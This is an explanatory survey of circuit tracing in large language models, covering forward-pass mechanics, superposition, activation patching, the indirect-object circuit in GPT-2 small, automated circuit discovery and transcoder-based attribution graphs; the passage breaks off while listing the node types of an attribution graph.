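# Circuit tracing in large language models: what case studies have shown, and why no one has explained a whole forward pass

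## What happens in a forward pass, and what would it mean to explain one?

Circuit tracing is a technique for finding out how a large language model arrives at its output. A researcher records the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, then follows how some internal parts activate others until the model produces a next word. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the field's task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. A language model's procedures come from an automatic training process, not a programmer. Training adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, to improve its predictions, and whatever methods the model has learned are somewhere in those weights.

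Researchers have traced parts of many computations this way, but they have not explained everything a large model computes to produce even one word. This is partly because of how the models work and partly because of what people mean by "explain".

### From a prompt to a probability

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a neural network design from 2017. A forward pass is one run of the model, from the input text to a probability for each possible next token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from the AI company Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued it with "Austin".

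A model handles text as tokens, which are words, word fragments and special characters. The Dallas prompt is about ten tokens long. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part. A large model has many layers; GPT-3, from 2020, has 96.

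Because the parts only ever add to the stream, the final vector at the last position, that of "is", is a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{token}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{head output} + \sum_{\text{layers}} \text{MLP output}$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this sum to measure how much each component contributes directly to the score of a predicted token. This measurement covers only the last step. The output of a component in layer 60 depends on what dozens of earlier components added, and following those dependencies backwards is the hard part of tracing.

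Attention moves information between positions. The starting vector for "is" contains nothing about Dallas, so if the answer is to depend on Dallas, some attention head has to bring that information over. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. At position $i$, a head computes

$$\text{head output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK} X^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

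where $X$ stacks the vectors at all positions up to $i$, and $d_h$ is the head's internal size, often 64 or 128. The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights $a_{ij}$ form the attention pattern, which fixes how much each position draws on each earlier one. The matrix $W_{QK}$, the QK circuit, determines where the head looks. The matrix $W_{OV}$, the OV circuit, determines what it copies from there.

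Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found small, complete examples of this division of labour in models with a single attention layer and no MLP. In one example, the text contains "Israel" and later a token "K". The QK circuit makes "K" attend back to "Israel", and the OV circuit then raises the probability of "nes" as the next token, towards completing "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. They also described a technique that later tracing methods rely on, in which researchers run the model once to record the attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns frozen. This makes an attention-only model's output scores a linear function of the input tokens, so each score is a sum of the individual tokens' contributions.

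The MLP layer works on each position separately, using neurons. Ferrando and colleagues write it as a sum over neurons $u$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

Each neuron compares the stream with its own input pattern $w^{\text{in}}_u$ and passes the result through a nonlinear function $g$, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The neuron then adds its output vector $w^{\text{out}}_u$, scaled by the result, to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, a 96-layer model has 384 neurons per dimension, all reading from and writing to the same stream. A normalization step rescales the stream vector to a standard size before each attention or MLP part reads it.

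After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The forward pass ends here, and a separate sampling step picks a token.

### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

Researchers who have the weights can see all of this. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* pointed out that they could record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But they lacked a way to interpret the recorded numbers.

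The natural place to start is with individual neurons, but some of them respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) found many neurons with a clear function in the image classifier InceptionV1, such as detecting curves at a particular angle, but also one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they make the connections between neurons especially hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, *Zoom In* notes, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that no one can examine separately.

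The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A space with $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. If each concept gets its own direction, the directions overlap slightly, so one active concept looks like weak activity in others. This interference does little harm when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping concepts then rarely occur together.

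In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress 20 artificial concepts into five dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were active all the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When the concepts were active less often, it stored more than five, at first by placing pairs of them in exactly opposite directions. This depended on the ReLU at the output, which filters out small amounts of noise; a purely linear network never stored more than five. Elhage, Hume and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalize from these toy networks to real ones.

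Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons still mixed unrelated meanings. They explain why with a small calculation. Suppose a single on-off neuron must help predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with a different right answer. If it fires in just one situation, the model can put all its probability on the right answer there but must split it evenly among three answers elsewhere, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires in two of the four, the model always splits its probability between two answers, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

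### Features

If the meaningful units are directions spread over many neurons, researchers need a method to find them. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that they trained on the activations of a finished model. It approximates each activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b) + b_e\big)_i$$

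The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct $x$ with a small squared error while keeping the sum of the activations $f_i$ low. Keeping the sum low leaves most of the $f_i$ at zero on any given input. The learned units are called features. Each is active on few inputs and often matches a concept a person can name. The model Bricken and colleagues studied had one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion of its activation vectors, and examined one set of 4,096 features closely.

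Bricken and colleagues left open whether a model consists of such features or whether they are a convenient description added afterwards. Most circuit tracing since then has still used features of this general type, particularly those of transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer rather than reconstruct a set of activations. The premise that neurons make poor units is now in dispute, because Arora, Wu and colleagues obtained equally compact circuits from plain neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

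### Circuits, and what counts as evidence for one

A circuit is a set of model components or features, with the causal links between them, that produces a behaviour. The definition has shifted slightly. Olah and colleagues treated the network's weights as the links, which are the same for every image. Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation on a specific task or dataset, and allow both the units and the links to change with the input. This change is more or less necessary for language models, because the attention pattern differs for every prompt, and so does the route by which one position influences another.

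Meeting the "causal" part of the definition takes more than a match between a feature and a concept. For example, one feature in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. This correlation is strong, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the feature. An autoencoder learns from activations alone, so it could pick up a pattern in the text that plays no part in the model's predictions.

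To settle this, Bricken and colleagues intervened, meaning they changed an internal activation and measured the effects downstream. They set the feature to zero, a step called ablation, and ran the rest of the model as usual. The model got worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, though in one example it got better at predicting a full stop, which many scripts share. The feature therefore affects the output in the way its label suggests. A claim about a circuit needs this kind of evidence for the links between features as well as for the features themselves. If the circuit is right, suppressing an early feature should weaken the later ones that supposedly depend on it and leave others alone.

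### Three different targets

A finding about "how the model does it" can aim at any of three targets, and accounts of this research often run them together.

The most modest goal is to explain one behaviour on one prompt, such as why the model outputs "Austin" and not "Houston". A handful of features and the links between them may explain this well, and interventions can test the explanation. Such an explanation can succeed while leaving most of the forward pass unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a certain mechanism operates in a certain context. They write that even the successful studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate on other prompts, but do not guarantee it.

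Explaining everything computed in one forward pass requires far more. The pass that favoured "Austin" also gave a probability to every other token in the vocabulary, tens of thousands of them in a typical model, and produced a prediction at each earlier position in the prompt. A full account would cover every attention pattern and every MLP layer at every position, whether or not it affected "Austin". The difficulty is making that account both complete and intelligible. Anyone with the weights can already list every multiplication in the pass, but the list wouldn't explain what the model computed.

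Explaining the model on all inputs is more ambitious still. The closest anyone has come is with one-layer, attention-only models, for which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues multiplied out the weights into tables that link input tokens directly to output tokens. These tables hold for every prompt and even predict mistakes. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", the way its weights factor means it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and they often observed errors of this kind. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries. They concluded that no algorithmic mystery remained, yet there was far too much for anyone to hold in their head. Adding one MLP layer produces what Bricken and colleagues called, in some sense, "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand", and even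 this approach fails on it.

A forward pass produces one token of output. To continue the text, the model runs again with that token added to its input, so a 500-token answer takes 500 forward passes. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning also takes many passes, each with intermediate steps that never appear in the text.

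## How were circuits found among attention heads, and what did those studies establish?

Most of the circuits that researchers traced in language models in 2022 and 2023 consisted of whole attention heads and whole MLP layers. The transformer design already separates these components, so researchers didn't have to identify the units first. They had to find which of them a behaviour depends on, out of hundreds in a small model and thousands in a large one.

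### Patching

Ablating a component removes everything it contributes, including much that is unrelated to the behaviour under study. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces an activation with its value on a second prompt that differs from the first in one chosen detail.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, works through an example in GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model from 2019. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right continuation is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the bag, so the right continuation is "John". The measure is the difference between two output scores:

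$$D = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on the corrupted prompt, overwrites one activation with its saved value, lets the later layers compute as usual, and measures how far $D$ moves. If $D$ is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, a patch that moves it from −3 to 0 restores half the difference between the two prompts.

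Nanda did this for the residual stream at every layer and position. In the early layers, only the patch at the giver's name had an effect, as expected, since no other token differs between the prompts. After layers 7 and 8, only the patch at the final position had an effect. Information about who gives the bag therefore moves directly from the name's position to the final position in those layers. The experiment doesn't show what form the information takes, because the pattern would be the same whether the model sends the giver's name to the end and avoids it there, or first works out which name occurs twice and sends that result.

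Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain why the two tests can give different results. If a later component needs both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either A or B is enough, corrupting A alone has no effect because B still works. They also warn that patching can only find components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with the same phrase about Joe Biden won't reveal which parts of the model determine that the answer is a country.

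Patching a head changes everything downstream of it, so the result doesn't show which route the effect took. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to isolate one route. They first record the model's activations on both prompts. Then they run the original prompt with one head set to its value from the other prompt and all other heads frozen at their original values, and record the resulting input to a chosen receiver. In a final run on the original prompt, they replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one and recompute everything after it. The receiver can be the final residual stream or one of a later head's three inputs: the query, which comes from the head's current position; the keys, which the head compares with the query to set how much attention each position gets; and the values, which it copies. *Localizing Model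 Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the method into a general formalism for claims about where in a model a behaviour is located.

All this is slow, because every patch needs its own forward pass. Nanda's attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient instead:

$$\Delta D \approx \big(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}\big) \cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

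The first factor is the change that the patch would make to activation $a$, and the second is how sensitive $D$ is to small changes in $a$. Two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes gradients, give both factors for every activation at once. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. The approximation is decent for small changes, such as one head's output, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream vector. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that make important components look unimportant, and proposed corrections. Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses and then checking them with real patches.

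### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bag, a task they call indirect object identification (IOI). They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

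A model can solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out these steps. They sort these heads into seven classes. In the class names, "S" stands for the subject, John.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
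| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, and pass on a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this signal to the final position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the final position and raise its score |
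| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to "Mary" in the same way but lower its score |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each head, they patched the direct path to the output with activations from a sentence containing three unrelated names, which removes the information the task requires. Patching a few late heads had large effects. Three of these, the name movers, gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers applied the heads' OV matrices to the vectors of many names. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then patched paths into the name movers' queries, which led them to the S-inhibition heads, and continued back towards the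 input.

Wang and colleagues also tested what information the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers, which could be the name to avoid or its position. They patched in the heads' outputs from sentences where one kind of information was reversed, and found that both kinds matter but position matters more. Reversing the name reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position reduced it to −0.99, so the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

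Wang and colleagues were surprised to find the backup heads. When they knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suspect that this comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Because other heads can compensate, an ablation can change the mechanism a researcher is trying to observe.

They tested the circuit against three criteria. One of these, faithfulness, requires the full model's average logit difference, $F(M)$, to be close to that of the circuit alone, $F(C)$. To measure $F(C)$, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names. $F(M)$ and $F(C)$ differed by 0.46, which means the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference.

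Faithfulness alone is weak evidence, however. If a model runs two redundant mechanisms side by side, a circuit that contains just one of them passes. Completeness therefore requires that the circuit and the model stay alike when they lose the same heads. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small. There are far too many subsets to check, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. The difference was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched step by step for the worst case, they found subsets that produced a difference of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the whole effect they set out to explain. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

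Minimality requires every head to contribute something. Each one did after the researchers removed a suitable set of other heads, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads shows why one test was not enough. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, but testing random subsets of its heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

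The circuit also led to a prediction that if the model finds the answer by looking for the name that doesn't repeat, repeating the correct name too should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, and that their account doesn't cover some of the S-inhibition heads' behavior.

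The largest gap is the MLP layers, which the study did not analyse. The model still did well on the task after any single MLP layer except the first was knocked out, but it failed when all the layers after the first were knocked out together. The model therefore needs something in those layers that the circuit does not include.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found another gap by looking at the model's rare mistakes. The circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong, though the second figure depends heavily on the method of ablation. Choosing between the two names at random would match half of the mistakes. On most of these prompts the circuit gives the right answer, so it cannot explain the model's error. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position raised the share of reproduced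 errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts and hardly changed agreement on correct answers, so heads that contribute little to correct answers can still be responsible for many errors.

### Automating the search

Finding the IOI circuit took many rounds of patching by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated this patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes, and works from the output back to the input. At each edge, it replaces the signal with its value on a corrupted prompt and measures how much this increases the difference between the output probabilities and those of the full model. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge.

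ACDC's best-known result concerns prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. An earlier manual study had found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in that study's circuit.

ACDC was less reliable elsewhere. When Conmy and colleagues set it to preserve the logit difference on the IOI task, it missed the negative name movers, because these heads lower the right answer's score and deleting them does not reduce that difference. Results also varied a lot with the choice of metric and corrupted prompts. The circuits found by hand, which served as the standard of comparison, probably contained unnecessary edges and lacked important ones. ACDC automates only the search, so a person still has to choose the behaviour, the prompts and the metric, and then work out what the surviving components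 do.

Within months, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the gradient approximation to edges. This method, edge attribution patching, recovered the known circuits better than ACDC on average and still needed only three passes. It became the basis for most of the automated search that followed.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

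GPT-2 small was far from the state of the art even in 2022. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same techniques on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Chinchilla got 68% of the questions right, while a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family did barely better than chance. Chinchilla has to work out which answer is right and then output the matching letter, and the study examined only the second step.

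They first calculated how much each component adds directly to the score of the right letter. Just 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance on the chosen questions. Several of the heads, named correct letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. Earlier heads move information from the text of the right answer to the final position, and this information determines where the correct letter heads attend.

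So the techniques for locating components worked on a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small, but explaining what the components do was harder. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions without loss of performance, and guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the heads should work just as well with other labels. But with random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently use both list position and something specific to the letters A to D.

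Lieberum and colleagues left much else unexplained. They set aside how the model determines the right answer, and described most of the circuit before the final components as undiscovered. They treated each MLP layer as a single unit. They had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They called their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory".

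### Comparing the methods

By 2024 there were many variants of patching, and Zhang and Nanda (2024) observed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that there was little consensus on how to use them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in *MIB* to compare methods on equal terms. It covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, on four models ranging from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

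For circuits, each method ranks the model's edges by importance, and the benchmark tests the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to the whole model. Each circuit gets a faithfulness score $f$. A score of 0 means it does no better than a model with every component ablated, and 1 means it prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. The main measure of error is the average distance from 1 over all circuit sizes:

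$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the edges. The best method on average was a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps between the two prompts. Its error on IOI was 0.03 for GPT-2 small and 0.01 for Llama 3.1, against about 0.75 for randomly chosen edges. On the harder science questions, its error for Llama 3.1 was 0.22. Exact patching of every edge was too slow for the larger models, and it did not always win where it was feasible. It scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they could afford too few examples for it, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many disappear together.

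A separate part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores a given variable, such as the answer to a question. In this part, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the plain coordinates of the model's internal vectors. In Gemma 2, on the easier science questions, swapping the variable changed the output as predicted in 70% of cases with autoencoder features and 82% with plain coordinates, averaged over layers. A method trained with knowledge of the variable reached 88%. These results count against assuming that features are better units, at least for variables that a researcher has defined in advance.

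*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that later entries improved the circuit scores somewhat by averaging several methods and by dropping edges whose effect changes sign between samples. Most of the reductions in CMD were small, and dropping edges did much worse than the baselines on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1. The methods remain in use. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) applies several of them to anchoring, the pull of an earlier value on a later judgement, and *PatchLens* (2026) adapts activation patching for non-experts. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns its importance scores by training, and extends the benchmark to individual neurons and autoencoder features.

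### Which components, but often not what they represent

The benchmark results show that researchers can now find small sets of connections that preserve a model's preference for the right answer, on narrow tasks and in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The nodes in the standard version are still whole heads and MLP layers, and Arora and colleagues point out that this is much coarser than a graph of features. A good score shows that task-relevant information passes through a head, but not what that information is.

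Lieberum and colleagues had already described this weakness in earlier circuit studies, which showed more about where information flows than about what it is, and so could not predict what a circuit would do on different inputs. Wang and colleagues did find out what information the S-inhibition heads carry by separating name from position, but they first had to guess those two candidates and then build a set of sentences for each combination. A plausible guess can also be only partly right, as with Chinchilla's correct letter heads. The problem is worse for MLP layers, because they have no attention pattern to suggest a guess, and a single node may contain thousands of neurons doing unrelated things. Feature-level tracing addresses this by using features as nodes in place of whole MLP layers.

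## How does tracing with transcoders work, step by step?

Sparse autoencoders give researchers features to use as nodes, but not the links between them. An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the model. Thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, lie between a feature before an MLP layer and a feature after it. Researchers can measure the connection on one prompt with patching or gradients, but it may be different on the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. If patching shows that this feature activates a later feature on one prompt, the researcher still doesn't know whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to.

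Their answer was the transcoder, an idea that other researchers had proposed but not explored. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for an MLP layer. It takes the same input $x$ as the layer and learns to give the same output:

$$z_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Each feature $i$ has two vectors. The encoder vector $e_i$ determines how strongly the feature activates, and the decoder vector $d_i$, scaled by the activation $z_i$, is what the feature adds to the residual stream. An MLP layer has the same form, with neurons in place of features. The transcoder has far more units. As with an autoencoder, training rewards accuracy while keeping nearly all of the units at zero on any given input. The loss is

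$$\big\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims.

With transcoders in place, the links between features come down to dot products. Leaving normalization aside, a feature $t$ in a later layer activates according to $e_t \cdot x$, where $x$ is the residual stream at that layer. Because the stream is a sum, the dot product splits into one term per earlier component. If the transcoders are accurate, the term for an earlier MLP layer splits further into one term per feature. At the same token position, an earlier feature $s$ contributes

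$$z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

to $t$. The activation $z_s$ depends on the prompt, but $d_s \cdot e_t$ depends only on the weights. A researcher who wants to know what else could activate $t$ can calculate this second factor for every earlier feature without running the model on any text.

Attention heads carry contributions from other positions. A head that attends to position $j$ with weight $a_{ij}$ contributes $a_{ij}\,(x_j W_{OV}) \cdot e_t$, and $x_j$ is again a sum that includes the features at position $j$. Dunefsky and colleagues started from a late feature, kept its largest contributors, repeated the calculation for each, and merged the resulting paths into a graph.

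Sometimes the weights alone suggest what a feature does. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first MLP layer, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how much each token in the vocabulary would add directly to its activation. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which all occur in European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

They also compared how readable transcoder and autoencoder features are. They took 50 random features of each kind from a 410-million-parameter model and, without knowing which kind each one was, looked for a pattern in the texts that activated it. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. On three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as autoencoders at preserving the model's predictions with few active features. This result may not hold everywhere. *Feature Superposition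 in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders and transcoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, found transcoders strictly worse than autoencoders on MLP outputs in six layers of the 2-billion-parameter model. But the main reason to use transcoders is that they make the links between features computable, which an autoencoder does not do even if it reconstructs MLP outputs better.

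### Features that write to several layers

Separate transcoders for each layer tend to produce long, repetitive graphs. In many models the residual stream vector grows from layer to layer, so older information fades after normalization unless the model keeps amplifying it. Each layer that amplifies it needs its own, nearly identical transcoder feature. When Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used per-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*, the graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a path of length seven made up entirely of "Copenhagen" features.

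Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ is the output of the MLP layer there, the feature activations $z^{\ell}$ and the reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

$$z^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

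JumpReLU outputs zero for values below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Each feature has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Training minimizes the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \big\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, z_i^{\ell}\big)$$

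Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. Because tanh levels off at 1, strengthening an already strongly active feature adds little to the penalty, so the penalty mostly discourages having many features active at once. Without the factor for decoder length, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match.

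Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of different sizes on the 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest had these results:

| Model | Features in the CLT | Normalized reconstruction error | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | about 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 21.7% | 235 |

The CLT for Haiku had almost twice the error of the smaller model's CLT, even though it had three times as many features and more of them were active.

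In the Copenhagen example, the CLT replaced the whole chain of repeated features with features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read and lowers the risk that one missing feature breaks the chain. But it can also hide something the model does. In the per-layer graph, "Copenhagen" features activated a "Denmark" feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other through later layers, which the CLT graph doesn't show. If the model works that way, the CLT gets the right result through different steps. A CLT also takes more compute to train, because it has many more decoder weights than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features.

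### From a replacement model to a local one

The simplest way to use a trained CLT is to replace all the MLP layers with it at once. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model. It runs like the original, including its attention layers, except that the CLT's reconstruction replaces every MLP output. Small reconstruction errors in early layers change the inputs to later ones, so the later features receive activations unlike any in their training data.

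With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. To leave out uninteresting predictions, Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure does not estimate agreement on ordinary text, where many tokens are easier to predict. Still, a replacement model that often gives a different answer cannot explain the original's answer.

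For this reason the researchers build a local replacement model, which applies to just one prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations. Then they make two changes to the replacement model:

- At every layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the MLP layer's real output minus the CLT's reconstruction.
- They freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators, the numbers by which normalization divides, at their recorded values.

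The local replacement model then has exactly the same activations and output scores as the original model on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the CLT is good. If the CLT's features never activated, the error terms would supply the whole output of every MLP layer, and the match would still be exact. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

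The frozen parts also make the effects of one feature on another linear. The original model has three kinds of nonlinear operation that prevent this: MLP neurons, the softmax in attention, and normalization. Features and constant error terms now replace the MLP neurons. With frozen attention patterns, each head is linear, as in the attention-only models of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues. Normalization divides the stream by a number that depends on the whole stream vector, but that number is now constant.

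So everything between one feature's output and another feature's input is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. If a source feature's activation doubles, its direct contribution to the target's pre-activation, the value before JumpReLU, also doubles. A contribution is direct if it doesn't pass through other features on the way. The remaining nonlinearity is the JumpReLU threshold inside each feature.

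Freezing attention also means the graph can show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. A feature that matters because it directs attention may therefore seem unimportant.

### Building the attribution graph

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model for one prompt. It has four kinds of node:

- an embedding node for each token of the prompt;
- a feature node for each active feature at each token position;
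- an error node for each layer and token position, which stands for what the CLT failed to reconstruct;
- an output node for each of the likeliest next tokens.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nobody can say what produced them.

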